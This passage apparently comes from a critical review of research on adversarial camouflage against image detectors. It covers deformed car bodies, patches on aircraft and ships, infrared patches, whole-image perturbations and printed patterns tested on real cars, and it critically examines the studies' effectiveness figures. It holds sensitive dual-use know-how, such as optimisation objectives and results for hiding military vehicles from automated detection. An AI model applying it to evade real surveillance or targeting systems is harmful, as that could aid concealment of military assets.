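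The design program followed the usual cycle of rendering a picture, scoring it and using the gradient to make a small change. For the score, it took the error measure from each detector's own training and supplied a false correct answer, an empty list of vehicles:

minimise over M: Σ λᵢ E[ Fᵢ( Dᵢ( I(M) ), ∅ ) ]

Here M is the car's shape, its surface or both, I(M) is the finished picture, and Dᵢ is one of the three detectors. Fᵢ measures how far that detector's output is from ∅, the empty list. E is the average over cars and backgrounds, and the weights λᵢ keep the three detectors' errors on a similar scale. The total falls as the detectors come closer to reporting no car. Each picture contained only one car, so the design could not depend on having several altered cars in the same picture.

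To change the shape, the program adjusted a flat map that gave a distance for each part of the bodywork. It then moved each vertex that far directly away from the car's centre. This made the car wider at the middle of a door and mostly longer at a corner. Vertices could move only outwards, so the result was the original car with material added. The program also mirrored the map to keep the car's weight balanced from side to side. All the car models shared one surface layout, so a single map fitted them all.

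The researchers limited the movement to a fraction of the car's width and called this fraction the perturbation magnitude. At a magnitude of 0.4, the body of a car 1.8 metres wide can grow by up to 72 centimetres, or about six pixels, on each side.

The most restricted pattern had blocks about 15 centimetres across on the roof and took its five colours from the satellite backgrounds. Other versions dropped one or more of its limits, such as the rule that kept the windows clear.

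The first renderer, PyTorch3D, supplied the gradients. For a more realistic test, the researchers rendered the altered cars over aerial photographs of New Zealand in Blender, a graphics program that models the physics of light.

### Effective attack success rate

Yeghiazaryan and colleagues rendered every test scene twice, once with ordinary cars and once with altered ones. The background, light, camera and positions stayed the same. Their correction for chance changes in detection gives the effective attack success rate:

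effective attack success rate = (newly missed − newly found) / originally detected

Suppose a scene contains 100 vehicles and the detector first finds 80. After the change, it misses 60 of those 80 but finds 2 that it missed before. The ordinary attack success rate is 60/80, or 75%. The effective rate is (60 − 2)/80, or 72.5%.

The correction matters most for weak camouflage. If the detector missed 5 of the 80 but found 9 others it had previously missed, the ordinary rate would be 6%, while the effective rate would be −5% because the change had made the vehicles easier to find overall.

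Neither rate gives the number of vehicles that stay hidden. In the first example, the detector finds 22 of the 100 vehicles after the change, but it had already missed 20 of the 100 in their ordinary paint. The measure also does not count new false alarms in empty parts of the image.

### Paint against shape in two renderers

The table gives the effective attack success rate, averaged over the three detectors.

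| Change to the car | PyTorch3D | Blender |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted pattern | 95.8% | 70.0% |
| Shape alone, magnitude 0.4 | 89.8% | 78.9% |
| Blocks in fixed colours | 35.7% | 55.9% |
| Blocks in fixed colours, plus shape at magnitude 0.2 | 86.8% | 75.8% |
| Blocks in fixed colours, windows clear (most practical) | 12.7% | 44.6% |
| Random blocks in fixed colours | 3.2% | 20.2% |

Yeghiazaryan and colleagues conclude that changing the shape alone is slightly less effective than an unrestricted pattern. That is true in PyTorch3D, the renderer used for the design, where the pattern leads by six points. But in Blender, which is more realistic, changing the shape leads by nine points and also outperforms all twelve kinds of optimised pattern, the best of which reached 74.7%.

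The unrestricted pattern lost 26 points between the two renderers and the deformation lost 11. The deformation may have lost less because a change of lighting alters every colour on the car but leaves its outline in almost the same pixels. The study did not test this. The backgrounds changed along with the renderer, and the detectors had trained only on PyTorch3D images. The sixfold rise for random blocks also suggests that the detectors were generally easier to disturb in Blender.

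Shape needed a very large change to get these results. A magnitude of 0.4 lets a car become up to 80% wider, and the researchers themselves call a deformation of this size impractical. They chose it by giving each magnitude a practicality value P, equal to one minus the magnitude, and combining P with the success rate E:

combined score = 2EP / (E + P)

At magnitude 0.4, E is 0.898 and P is 0.6, which gives a combined score of 0.72. At magnitude 0.2, P is 0.8, so a success rate above about 65% would have given a higher score. If the researchers tried 0.2 on ordinary cars, as they did on patterned ones, the success rate must have been lower than that.

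The experiment also lacks a control for shape. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues tested four kinds of random pattern but report no tests of random deformations. A car with 70-centimetre bulges might defeat the detectors wherever the bulges were, and it might not look like a car to a human analyst either. We therefore can't tell how much of the 79% came from optimisation rather than the size of the change.

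The result is only modest evidence that the detectors normally rely on outline, because the deformation also stretched the cars' surfaces and changed their shading and shadows. The deformed cars did keep their original colours, so familiar colours were not enough for recognition.

Adding a deformation of magnitude 0.2 to a pattern of fixed-colour blocks raised the success rate from 36% to 87% in PyTorch3D and from 56% to 76% in Blender. The Blender result was close to that for deformation alone at twice the magnitude. A moderate change of outline can evidently make up for much of the weakness of a restricted pattern. With unrestricted patterns, the combined score was best without deformation, because the patterns alone left little room for improvement.

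### Practicality and its cost

The researchers also rated each design as good, neutral or bad on production cost, ease of installation and ease of operation, with separate marks for paint and shape. The most practical pattern scored +3. The unrestricted pattern and the deformation each scored −3, and blocks combined with a deformation scored −2. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues conclude that practicality and effectiveness are inversely related.

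The table broadly supports them, but the relationship is not consistent. A combined design with fixed colours and no blocks had the worst practicality score, −6, but reached only 70.4% in Blender. The version with blocks was both more practical and more effective. The scores are the researchers' own judgements, and they acknowledge that a stricter study would use data from real users. They had in mind a car in normal use, which needs clear windows and a body that fits the road. A parked truck under a net doesn't need these until it moves.

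Nobody in this study built or photographed an altered car. The researchers measured the effect of their designs on three detectors trained on computer-generated scenes. On real photographs, these detectors reached an average precision of only 50% to 63%, while copies trained on real photographs scored above 80%. The researchers also used all three to create the designs, so the results don't show whether the designs would work against other detectors. The cars were ordinary small vehicles, and a long truck with a separate cab might give different results.

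### Familiar vehicles in unfamiliar poses

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) changed an object's silhouette by turning and moving it, not deforming it. They rendered 30 3D objects, 20 of them vehicles, on a plain background and showed the pictures to Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet. It named 83% correctly in ordinary upright views. When the position and all three rotations were random, it named the median object correctly in only 3.09% of pictures.

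Random poses include fire engines lying on their roofs and buses far from the camera, so the 3% combines the effects of size and angle. In a second experiment, Alcorn and colleagues separated these effects by starting from poses that the network had classified correctly and changing one setting at a time to a random value. The median failure rate was 69% when they turned the object left or right, 83% when they tipped it forwards or backwards, and 81% when they rolled it sideways.

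Small rotations also sometimes caused errors. For a typical object and starting pose, the smallest rotation that produced a wrong label was between 8 and 10 degrees. This is the minimum from many random attempts, so other rotations of the same size may not cause an error.

In a 2018 study, Alcorn and colleagues took poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with high confidence and tested them on the detector YOLOv3, using the 13 objects whose classes it was trained to recognise. YOLOv3 also misclassified 75.5% of these poses. Newer models trained on more varied pictures may do better.

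Rotating an object changes its outline but also hides some parts and reveals others. The network was far more accurate with ball-shaped objects, which keep the same outline from every side. But their surfaces also look similar from every side, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the outline either.

Alcorn and colleagues then retrained another network, AlexNet, on pictures of their objects in the difficult poses. Its error rate on new poses of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%, but for seven other objects of the same classes it was still 89.2%. The network had apparently learned how those particular objects look from many sides, but not enough about the shape of buses or taxis in general.

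A satellite detector's training images normally show trucks from directly above, pointing in every direction. It is more likely to struggle with oblique views, or with views of a truck on its side. Camouflage trials with cameras therefore need the same control for viewing angle as Shaya's radar tests.

### Shape changes that work through shading

A change to an object's 3D shape need not alter its silhouette. *MeshAdv* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2018) took models of seven kinds of object, including aeroplanes and bicycles, and gave them a surface with no pattern. A program then shifted the vertices very slightly to make a classifier give a particular wrong label, with a penalty for moving neighbouring vertices in different directions.

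The two classifiers, DenseNet and Inception-v3, recognised every original object in the chosen views. Averaged over all the target labels, the altered objects fooled DenseNet 100% of the time and Inception-v3 99.8% of the time. People in a user study could still recognise the altered objects.

Such small movements hardly change the outline. The effect must come largely from shading, because tilting part of a surface changes how much light it reflects towards the camera. Alcorn and colleagues similarly argue that the minute changes of geometry in a similar method are equivalent to changes of texture. A slightly dented bonnet can thus affect a classifier much as paint does, so the near-perfect success rate is poor evidence about silhouettes.

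The main results also apply to fixed cameras and lighting. Designing for several views improved success when the camera moved. Xiao and colleagues report that altered objects could also fool models in a second, photorealistic renderer whose settings the program had no access to. The program first estimated the camera position by matching the object's silhouette, then estimated the lighting.

### Silhouettes with no surface at all

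The opposite experiment removes the surface and optimises only the contour. Wang, Yong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks*, describe a closed outline with a Fourier series:

z(t) = Σ cₖ e^(ikt), with k running from −K to K

As t goes from 0 to 2π, z(t) traces the outline once. A single term with k = 1 draws a circle, adding k = −1 can stretch it into an ellipse, and higher terms add finer bumps. To fill in the shape, the program calculates each pixel's winding number, the number of times the outline goes round it, which is zero for pixels outside. The calculation supplies gradients, so the program can adjust the coefficients cₖ until a classifier gives the plain shape a chosen label.

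For a shape designed as a polar bear, ResNet-50 gave that label a probability of 1.1% with K = 5 and 98.9% with K = 25, which required only 51 coefficients. Wang and colleagues repeated the process for all 1,000 ImageNet categories and seven networks. With more than 20 terms, the success rate was about 90% for Swin and above 96% for most of the others.

These networks can therefore assign a label from a contour alone, but the contour of a real object may not be enough. In Baker and colleagues' tests, VGG-19 recognised only half of the black silhouettes, which came from real objects. Wang and colleagues instead computed each shape for the network that classified it. One shape looked like a fish to people, and the network also labelled it a fish. Another, which the network labelled a golden retriever with 82% confidence, was much more abstract.

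Wang and colleagues also used the shapes to cover parts of pictures. Hiding a great white shark's teeth and dorsal fin, about 26% of the picture, made ResNet-50 label it a hammerhead, which is also a shark. By analogy, a net over a truck's most distinctive parts might make a model misidentify the type of truck but still classify it as a truck.

### Infrared patches with an optimised shape

In a further test, Wang and colleagues placed a patch of one colour over a person and optimised only the patch's outline. They report that this was enough to hide the person from detectors. Infrared researchers had already used this idea, because insulating material looks almost uniformly grey in a thermal image. Wei, Yu and Huang (2023), in *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations*, optimised the patch's location and shape.

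Their program chooses which pixels of a person or vehicle the patch covers so as to lower the detector's highest score. With no other requirement, it produced scattered dots and succeeded in every test image. Adding a term that rewarded adjacent covered pixels produced a single solid shape that someone could cut out. The success rate then fell to 93.6%, a much smaller drop than Yeghiazaryan and colleagues found with their most restricted pattern.

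Wei and colleagues also separated shape from position, in simulated attacks on a YOLOv3 pedestrian detector:

| Patch | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Neither shape nor position optimised | 0% |
| Simple shapes in the optimised position | 54% |
| Optimised shape in random positions | 60% |
| Both optimised | 94% |

The control in the first row never worked, so a cold patch somewhere on the body was not enough to explain the result. Shape and position contributed about equally.

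In a physical test against an aerial vehicle detector, the patch hid the vehicle in 696 of 750 video frames (92.8%). Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the video contains far fewer than 750 independent tests. Wei and colleagues give no figure for a plain patch on the vehicle. In tests with people, the success rate fell from 94.7% at four metres to 77.3% at six.

The outline optimised here is that of the patch, which stays inside the silhouette of the person or vehicle. A cold patch at the edge might blend into cold ground and make the target look as if a piece were missing, but a patch in the middle adds false edges, much as a painted blotch does in an ordinary photograph. These results therefore do not measure how much thermal detectors depend on a vehicle's own outline.

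Later patches are designed to be less specific to one picture or background. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) uses smooth curved blocks and a single design for many people, whereas Wei and colleagues computed a new patch for each target. *AdvDyn* (2026) points out that fine stripes and grids blur at long range because thermal cameras have low resolution, and that a fixed patch cannot adapt when the background temperature changes. Its proposed patch uses electrical control to change how strongly it emits heat.

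## Patterns added digitally to real photographs

A simulator draws both the vehicle and its surroundings, so a detector may fail partly because of how they are drawn. Researchers can avoid some of this problem by digitally adding the pattern to a photograph of a real target. The haze, clutter and sensor noise in the image are then real, and so is the target's outline.

A pattern added digitally to a photograph may have colours that ink or paint can't reproduce. It doesn't sag over a curved wing or reflect the sun, and because it hasn't passed through the lens, it can be sharper than any real marking at that distance. The results are therefore probably closer to an upper limit on the pattern's effect outdoors than to a forecast of it.

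### Patches on aircraft seen from above

Large aircraft are hard to cover with nets, and their outlines may still be recognisable when covered. Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial patch camouflage against aerial detection*, proposed laying an adversarial patch over a small part of the aircraft instead. They assumed that a detector searches drone footage first and a human operator sees only what it flags, so the patch had to fool only the detector.

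Their target was YOLOv2, an early YOLO detector already trained on DOTA, a collection of about 2,800 satellite and aerial images. They had large military assets in general in mind, but tested the method only on aeroplanes, using 2,200 image tiles to design the patches and 850 to test them. The program pasted a random patch on every aeroplane in a batch of tiles and then adjusted it to lower this total:

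L = αL_nps + βL_tv + L_obj

L_obj is the detector's highest confidence, anywhere in the image, that a box contains an object. L_nps rises when the patch uses colours that a printer can't reproduce, and L_tv rises when neighbouring pixels differ sharply. The weights α and β control how much these two terms count. Each time before pasting the patch, the program rotated it to a random angle and varied its size, noise and contrast. Aircraft seen from above can point in any direction, so the finished patterns were mostly circular.

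Each design had a control, a patch of random coloured pixels in the same position. The scores below are average precision in per cent.

| Patch | Share of the aeroplane's box | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large, on the aeroplane | 4% | 52.6 | 5.6 |
| One small, on the aeroplane | 1% | 94.0 | 37.8 |
| Two smaller, on the aeroplane | 1.1% | 95.4 | 48.9 |
| One small, less colourful | 1% | 94.3 | 77.4 |
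| One large, beside the aeroplane | 4% | 99.0 | 83.3 |

Without a patch, the score is 100% by definition, because the researchers used the detector's detections on the original images as the correct answers.

The large patch had the strongest effect, but a random patch of the same size halved the score. Optimisation made more difference with the small patch, which lowered the score to 56 points below its control, compared with 47 points for the large patch. Splitting the small patch in two did not make it more effective, and moving the large patch off the aeroplane removed most of its effect.

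Muted colours also made the small patch much weaker, so a plain, brightly coloured patch might have lowered the score too. Adhikari and colleagues did not test one, and their controls do not rule this out because random coloured pixels average out to grey.

Patches worked best at the size they were designed for. The large design, when shrunk to the small size, reduced average precision only to 70.3%, while the pattern designed at that size reduced it to 37.8%. This could matter in practice because a single printed sheet would cover a much larger share of a fighter than of an airliner.

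The small patch left the wings, the tail and nearly all of the surface visible, and the patch beside the aeroplane covered none of it. The failures must therefore have come from the computed pattern interfering with the detector rather than from hiding the aeroplane's shape, so they are poor evidence about whether YOLOv2 normally recognises aircraft by outline.

Adhikari and colleagues expected a printed patch to have a similar effect because printed patterns had worked in earlier tests with people. They had not tried one on an aircraft, and YOLOv2 was the only detector they tested.

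### Frigates labelled as civilian ships

The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment studied classification instead of detection. In *Adversarial camouflage for naval vessels*, Aurdal, Løkken and colleagues (2019) trained one network to distinguish military from civilian ships. They trained a second network, a generator, to confuse the first by drawing patterns on parts of the ships. The patterns were very effective against the network used to design them.

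In *Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels* (2020), Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues tested whether such patterns also fooled other networks. They used seven ResNet classifiers with 18 to 101 layers. Four were trained on 3,600 greyscale photographs to distinguish frigates from cruise ships, and the other three were trained on 93,000 to distinguish military from civilian ships.

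The researchers marked an area on each frigate by hand for the generator to fill. They blurred the edges of the area and made the pattern slightly transparent to imitate paint. As controls, they filled the same area with a chequerboard or with pieces of cruise-ship photographs. Every classifier still labelled the frigates military with high confidence, so an unusual surface was not enough to cause a misclassification.

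The optimised patterns transferred poorly to other networks. One designed against the 18-layer frigate-and-cruise-ship network fooled that network on five of six test frigates. Among the networks trained on the same photographs, it fooled the 34-layer one only once and made the 50-layer one less reliable. It did not affect any of the three military-and-civilian networks.

A pattern designed against the 18-layer military-and-civilian network transferred slightly better, fooling the 18-layer frigate-and-cruise-ship network in one of the six test pictures. Løkken and colleagues suggest the difference arose because the larger set of training photographs included the smaller one. They also call the results somewhat inconclusive, which is fair with so few test pictures.

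They then designed a pattern against all four frigate-and-cruise-ship networks at once, aiming to push each network's confidence in "military" below 25%. Each network labelled at least two of the six frigates civilian and at least one military. The pattern was tested only on the four networks it was designed against, so the test doesn't show whether it would work on others.

Earlier that year, in *Robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels*, Løkken, Brattli and colleagues (2020) had tested the classifier on pictures whose patterns they had degraded in various ways. The more they degraded a pattern, the less it fooled the network. According to Løkken and colleagues' later summary, lost contrast or resolution did more harm than added noise or clutter. That is a serious weakness for a painted ship, because haze lowers contrast and distance lowers resolution. Initial results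 suggested that degrading the patterns while training the generator could make them more robust.

### A faint pattern over the whole image

At the Dutch research organisation TNO, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024), in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, changed the whole picture instead of the vehicle. They used videos of nine vehicles, seven of them military, at distances from 1 to 4.5 kilometres. The videos were in visible light by day and in mid-wave infrared by day and night. For each of these three conditions, the researchers trained a separate YOLOv3 detector and added a fixed pattern n to every frame x:

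x′ = x + n, with every value of n between −8/255 and +8/255

The limit is about 3% of the full brightness range, so a pixel with a brightness of 120 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 ends up between 112 and 128. The program started with a random n. As in Yeghiazaryan and colleagues' study, it adjusted n step by step to bring the detector's output closer to an empty list, but here n had to stay within the limit. The researchers thought untrained people would not notice the result, though a trained operator might.

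They designed the pattern using two vehicles, an infantry fighting vehicle and a civilian SUV, and tested it on the other seven. The median is for those seven.

| Images | Original mAP | mAP with the pattern | Median fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared, day | 0.62 | 0.02 | 97% |
| Infrared, night | 0.63 | 0.08 | 89% |
| Visible light, day | 0.70 | 0.19 | 78% |

The abstract gives a median fall of over 95%, but this is true only of daytime infrared. It gives the same figure for a pattern designed at 1,500 metres and tested at seven other distances, but the median fall in the results by distance is 90%. Both effects are still large. In the distance test, random noise of the same strength lowered the mean score by less than 1%, and a shuffled copy of the pattern lowered it by 16%, so most of the effect came from the arrangement of the pixels.

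Mean average precision can fall without the detector missing more vehicles. When the researchers halved the strength of the pattern, the score fell from 0.59 to 0.39, but the detector found 72% of the vehicles, compared with 70% without the pattern. With the pattern at full strength, it found only 4%.

The patterns did not transfer well between sensors. One designed for daytime infrared lowered the score by 39% in nighttime infrared and by 29% in visible light. One designed for visible light lowered the two infrared scores by only 7% and 2%. These tests changed both the images and the detector, so they don't show which change mattered more. The test on the seven "new" vehicles was also easier than it might seem, because the detector had trained on them and they drove the same kind of circle as the other two, probably over much the same ground.

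Van Lier and colleagues call this cyberattack a worst case because it assumes a fully compromised system. The designer needs complete knowledge of the detector's internal calculations, and whoever uses the pattern must be able to alter the camera or its output. They think the attack is unlikely to succeed against a well-secured military system but could have severe consequences if it did. Paint could not reproduce the pattern, which also covers the ground and sky and stays fixed in the frame while the vehicle moves.

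### Camouflage drawn from the scene

Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, came closer to traditional camouflage by making a vehicle resemble part of its surroundings. They used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with ControlNet, an add-on that makes it follow a given layout. In one version, the vehicle looks like the area immediately around it. A moving vehicle would then need constant repainting, so in the other version it copies something common in that type of scene, such as the sky for an aeroplane or trees for a car in a car park.

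In the first stage of training, ControlNet learned to match the vehicle's appearance to the chosen area while keeping the vehicle's original pattern of light and dark, which preserves edges such as window frames. This stage did not use a detector. The second stage added one term that rewarded making a detector classify the vehicle as background, and another that kept the colours close to those learned in the first stage.

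The researchers attacked Faster R-CNN and the transformer-based ViTDet on 400 everyday photographs from COCO and 728 aerial photographs of New Zealand. The scores below are average precision in per cent, and the ranges cover both versions.

| Photographs and treatment | Faster R-CNN | ViTDet |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday, original | 86 | 91 |
| Everyday, blended only | 65–67 | 72–74 |
| Everyday, blended and optimised | 15–17 | 13–19 |
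| Aerial, original | 98 | 98 |
| Aerial, blended only | 77–92 | 53–85 |
| Aerial, blended and optimised | 18–28 | 11–14 |

The "blended only" rows are the most relevant to ordinary camouflage, because no detector influenced those patterns. Faster R-CNN kept at least three-quarters of its score. ViTDet kept slightly more than that on everyday photographs but lost almost half its score in one version of the aerial test. Both detectors could evidently use cues that survived the change of colour and texture. These may have included inner edges as well as the outline, since the method preserved light and dark areas. Real paint that also matched the brightness of the ground might work better.

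The optimised patterns did not depend mainly on fine texture. Fang and colleagues smoothed the edited everyday photographs with a bilateral filter, which Burgert and colleagues had used to weaken texture, but Faster R-CNN's score recovered only to 21–25%.

Fang and colleagues claim better "human-perceived stealthiness" in their abstract, but their main test did not measure whether people overlooked the vehicles. Participants saw the original photograph with the vehicle marked by a box, the area it was supposed to resemble, and edits by three methods, then chose the best match. They chose Fang and colleagues' edit 53% of the time when it copied the immediate surroundings and 85% when it copied a common feature of the scene. In a second test, participants chose the most natural-looking of several variants of the method. Neither test would show whether a car edited to resemble a tree was still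 conspicuous on tarmac.

Transfer to other models was much stronger than in the Norwegian work. On detectors not used in the design, including YOLOv5 and YOLOv8, average precision fell from 86–98% to 11–40%. The researchers also asked vision-language models whether each picture contained a vehicle. Accuracy fell from 96% to about 11% on the aerial pictures and from 88% to about 32% on the everyday ones. They report no "blended only" results for these models, so some of the drop may have occurred because the vehicles had become hard to see.

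For a physical test, the team projected 15 edited pictures onto 3D-printed models in a nearly dark room and photographed the results. They reported an attack success rate of 100%, but the detection thresholds were unusually high, at 0.948 for the aerial scenes and 0.806 for the everyday ones. For some groups, they reported only that the highest scores after the attack were below 0.55 or below 0.71, so some of these vehicles might still have counted as detected at the threshold of 0.5 in our truck example. The team also designed each pattern from a photograph taken in the same set-up, so the test did not include a change of viewing angle or daylight.

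Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not model 3D geometry, materials or changes of viewpoint. It edits one picture at a time, and the colours in each picture depend on both the paint and the light falling on it. The method therefore does not produce a paint scheme that would look right from the front, the side and above, which is the aim of patterns designed on full 3D models.

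### Attacker knowledge and physical limits

In all four lines of work, the designers had full access to at least one model. The four differ in how well the patterns worked on other models and in whether anyone could put the patterns on a real object.

| Work | Success without access to the model | Physical form |
|---|---|---|
| Adhikari and colleagues, aircraft | Not tested | A flat patch in printable colours |
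| Løkken and colleagues, frigates | Weak, on six pictures | Paint on part of the ship, if it stays sharp at a distance |
| Van Lier and colleagues, military vehicles | Weak between sensors, each with its own detector | None, since it needs access to the camera or its output |
| Fang and colleagues, vehicles | Strong on several public models | A different pattern for each picture, so far only projected onto small models |

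Fang and colleagues provide the best evidence of the four that a pattern can fool models its designers had no access to, but each of their patterns is designed for a single view. The aircraft patch would be the easiest of the four to make, though its results apply only to YOLOv2, the detector used to design it.

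## Trials with printed and painted objects

Ink, daylight and the camera lens all alter a pattern on a real object before it reaches the detector. Researchers were already arguing in 2017 about how much of the pattern's effect survives, based on tests with road signs.

### The dispute over altered road signs

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, trace the argument to Kurakin and colleagues, who printed digitally altered pictures, photographed them with a phone and gave the photographs to a classifier. The alterations worked less well than they had before printing. In *No need to worry about adversarial examples in object detection in autonomous vehicles* (2017), Lu and colleagues confirmed this loss for pictures seen from different distances and angles. A stop sign appears at many sizes as a car approaches, so they expected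 a pattern to fool the car's detector only briefly.

Eykholt and colleagues (2018) altered stop signs with posters or black-and-white stickers designed to work under changing viewing conditions. They refined expectation over transformation (averaging over many views) by adding real photographs of a printed sign from different distances and angles. Du and colleagues object that this is laborious because every new design needs its own printed sign and set of photographs.

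Fooling a detector is harder than fooling a classifier. Duan, Chen and colleagues point out in *Learning Coated Adversarial Camouflages for Object Detectors* that a detector examines an object in many boxes of different sizes, and a camouflage pattern has to mislead it in all of them. They also cite a 2018 paper by Song, Eykholt and colleagues in which stickers made detectors miss a stop sign.

Later trials showed that a pattern averaged over many views can work on a real object from a range of distances and angles, so the title of Lu and colleagues' paper overstated their case. But they were right that distance matters, and in a 2026 trial on a full-size car, most of the effect seen in simulation disappeared.

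### Miniature vehicles

Duan and colleagues (2022) designed a pattern to make the detector Faster R-CNN label a jeep as a person. The pattern covered the jeep's body but left its wheels, windows and lights unchanged. They 3D-printed one patterned jeep, put it on a turntable and filmed it with a phone from all sides and in different light.

Average precision was low when the phone was close and rose as the phone moved away, probably because it captured the pattern less clearly from farther away. Distances were measured in vehicle lengths, with five tests at each. The main paper does not report the number of frames or a score for a plain printed jeep. The controls come from simulation, where the detector's average precision was 100% for the original jeep, 91% for a random texture and 6% for the optimised texture. On YOLOv5, which was not used to design the texture, the figures were 100%, 89%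 and 49%.

In the simulation, the pattern was less effective from the side. One version of Faster R-CNN scored 85% on side views and 53% on views from all directions. Heat maps showed that the pattern moved a network's attention from the jeep's body to its wheels, which supports Liang and colleagues' explanation that visible tyres help detectors. But the maps are only indirect evidence of what Faster R-CNN used, because the researchers made them with a network called VGG16 and the label "jeep", which is not among the categories Faster R-CNN had learned from COCO.

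In *PhyCamo* (2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues wrapped seven patterns, including their own, round a 1:64 model Audi. All seven were designed against YOLOv3. The table compares attack success rates for two of them in simulation and on the model car.

| Pattern and test | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhyCamo, simulation | 96.7% | 77.6% | 77.8% | 69.1% |
| PhyCamo, 1:64 model | 75.2% | 68.5% | 75.1% | 80.1% |
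| FCA, simulation | 63.3% | 6.7% | 67.0% | 53.6% |
| FCA, 1:64 model | 50.6% | 27.5% | 48.8% | 55.7% |

Both patterns lost some of their effect on YOLOv3, but FCA's success against YOLOv5 quadrupled. Printing is unlikely to improve a pattern, so YOLOv5 may be worse at recognising a toy car than a simulated one. The main paper gives no result for the toy car without a pattern, which would settle this. Its text reports an average physical success rate of 90.3% for PhyCamo against YOLOv3, but its table gives 75.2%.

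The researchers photographed the model from several distances and heights and report that PhyCamo was relatively stable across them. They acknowledge that their method cannot handle how the pattern blurs as the camera moves away.

A 1:64 car one metre from the camera takes up as much of the picture as a real car at 64 metres. However, one metre of air contains almost no haze, and ink, gloss and camera focus don't scale down with the car. Miniatures therefore test printing and changes of angle well, but long-range photography poorly.

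### Real cars photographed from above

Du and colleagues tested two designs with real cars and a version of YOLOv3 that they had trained on overhead pictures and had full access to. One design was a 119 by 84 centimetre sheet for the car's roof. The other was three strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, so the car itself needed no alteration.

The researchers photographed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They used 780 photographs of the street and 500 of the car park to design the patterns, then returned to both sites to test the printed versions. Each site had a fixed camera height, so the trial covered a much narrower range of views than a turntable does. The researchers added rain, snow and fog digitally.

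In the car park, two cars scored above 0.9 without a pattern, but 0.32 and 0.40 with a patterned sheet on the roof. In the street, the strips lowered one car's score from 0.914 to 0.288. Du and colleagues measure success by the proportional fall in score, which was 68% for this car. These results are for three individual cars, not averages, and the comparison is with bare cars. Testing a blank sheet of the same size would show how much of the fall came from covering part of the roof.

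The strips changed neither the car's surface nor its outline, so, like Adhikari and colleagues' digital patches, they provide little evidence about whether a detector relies on outline. The digital patch placed beside an aeroplane had much less effect, but it did not surround the aircraft on three sides.

Trials like this are still uncommon. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, which also tests printed patches on a detector trained on overhead pictures of cars, describes physical attacks in aerial images as relatively underexplored.

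### Clothing filmed by a drone

Camouflage is harder to design for clothing than for bodywork because clothing folds and the wearer's outline changes with every step. For *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) printed a pattern on a long-sleeved T-shirt and trousers. A drone filmed one person wearing them outdoors in various poses, from several angles and distances. The researchers had designed the pattern against Faster R-CNN and also tested it on RetinaNet, SSD, YOLOv3 and YOLOv8.

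They report that the clothing remained effective, but give no frame count, distances in metres or light levels. They also did not test plain clothes. Their success rate is the share of frames in which the detector did not find the person, so it includes any frames in which the detector would have missed someone in an ordinary shirt.

In simulation, the pattern succeeded against Faster R-CNN 93.0% of the time, but against YOLOv3 only 40.3%. When the researchers did not vary the person's apparent size during training, success against Faster R-CNN fell to 59.0%. This supports both sides of the 2017 dispute, since changes of distance weakened the pattern and designing for them recovered much of the loss.

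Yan and colleagues designed the clothing for camera angles only 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal, although they present it as protection against drones. A drone directly overhead would film mostly the wearer's head and shoulders. Their evidence that the pattern looks natural is a colour-similarity score, which rose from 64% to 75% when the program favoured common military colours. They did not test whether people overlooked the wearer.

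### One pattern in simulation, on a model and on a real car

Di, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, compared one pattern's effect in simulation, on a 1:24 scale model and on a real Peugeot 307. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

An earlier project had designed the pattern against YOLOv3 for a different car. Di and colleagues therefore had to fit each part of it to the corresponding part of the Peugeot, blend the joins and enlarge it with software that sharpens low-resolution images. They printed the result on matte film and covered the bodywork with it.

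The researchers pointed the car north, south, east and west in turn, and photographed it while walking round it at a "close" and a "far" distance. They don't give these distances in metres. They took more pictures from a roof about two storeys up. The main set has 394 daytime photographs, including pictures of the plain car taken about a week earlier. All six detectors had been trained on everyday photographs from the COCO dataset. The miss rate in this table is the percentage of cars the detector failed to find.

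| Detector | Average precision, plain | Average precision, patterned | Miss rate, plain | Miss rate, patterned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 98.8 | 94.1 | 3.9 | 17.0 |
| YOLOv8 | 98.7 | 95.9 | 4.7 | 10.5 |
| YOLO11 | 99.0 | 97.2 | 4.4 | 7.4 |
| SSD | 99.5 | 98.5 | 14.1 | 12.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 97.4 | 92.0 | 13.6 | 10.4 |
| RT-DETR | 99.5 | 98.4 | 0.0 | 2.5 |

YOLOv5 was the worst affected detector, but it still found the patterned car in 83% of cases. SSD and Faster R-CNN missed the patterned car less often than the plain one. Di and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the two sets of photographs were taken a week apart. If so, the delay could also have affected the results for other detectors, whose miss rates rose by a few points. Di and colleagues did not test a random pattern.

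Their confidence threshold was a low 0.25. At that setting, the three example cars in Du and colleagues' trial would probably still have counted as detected. In one picture, the pattern lowered the Peugeot's score from 0.90 to 0.74, so the car would still be detected even at a threshold of 0.5.

The next table gives miss rates for the plain and patterned car in each kind of test.

| Detector | Simulation | 1:24 model | Real car |
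|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 28.8% → 59.5% | 31.6% → 19.8% | 3.9% → 17.0% |
| YOLOv8 | 29.2% → 63.2% | 39.7% → 47.3% | 4.7% → 10.5% |
| RT-DETR | 13.1% → 63.3% | 32.8% → 62.8% | 0.0% → 2.5% |

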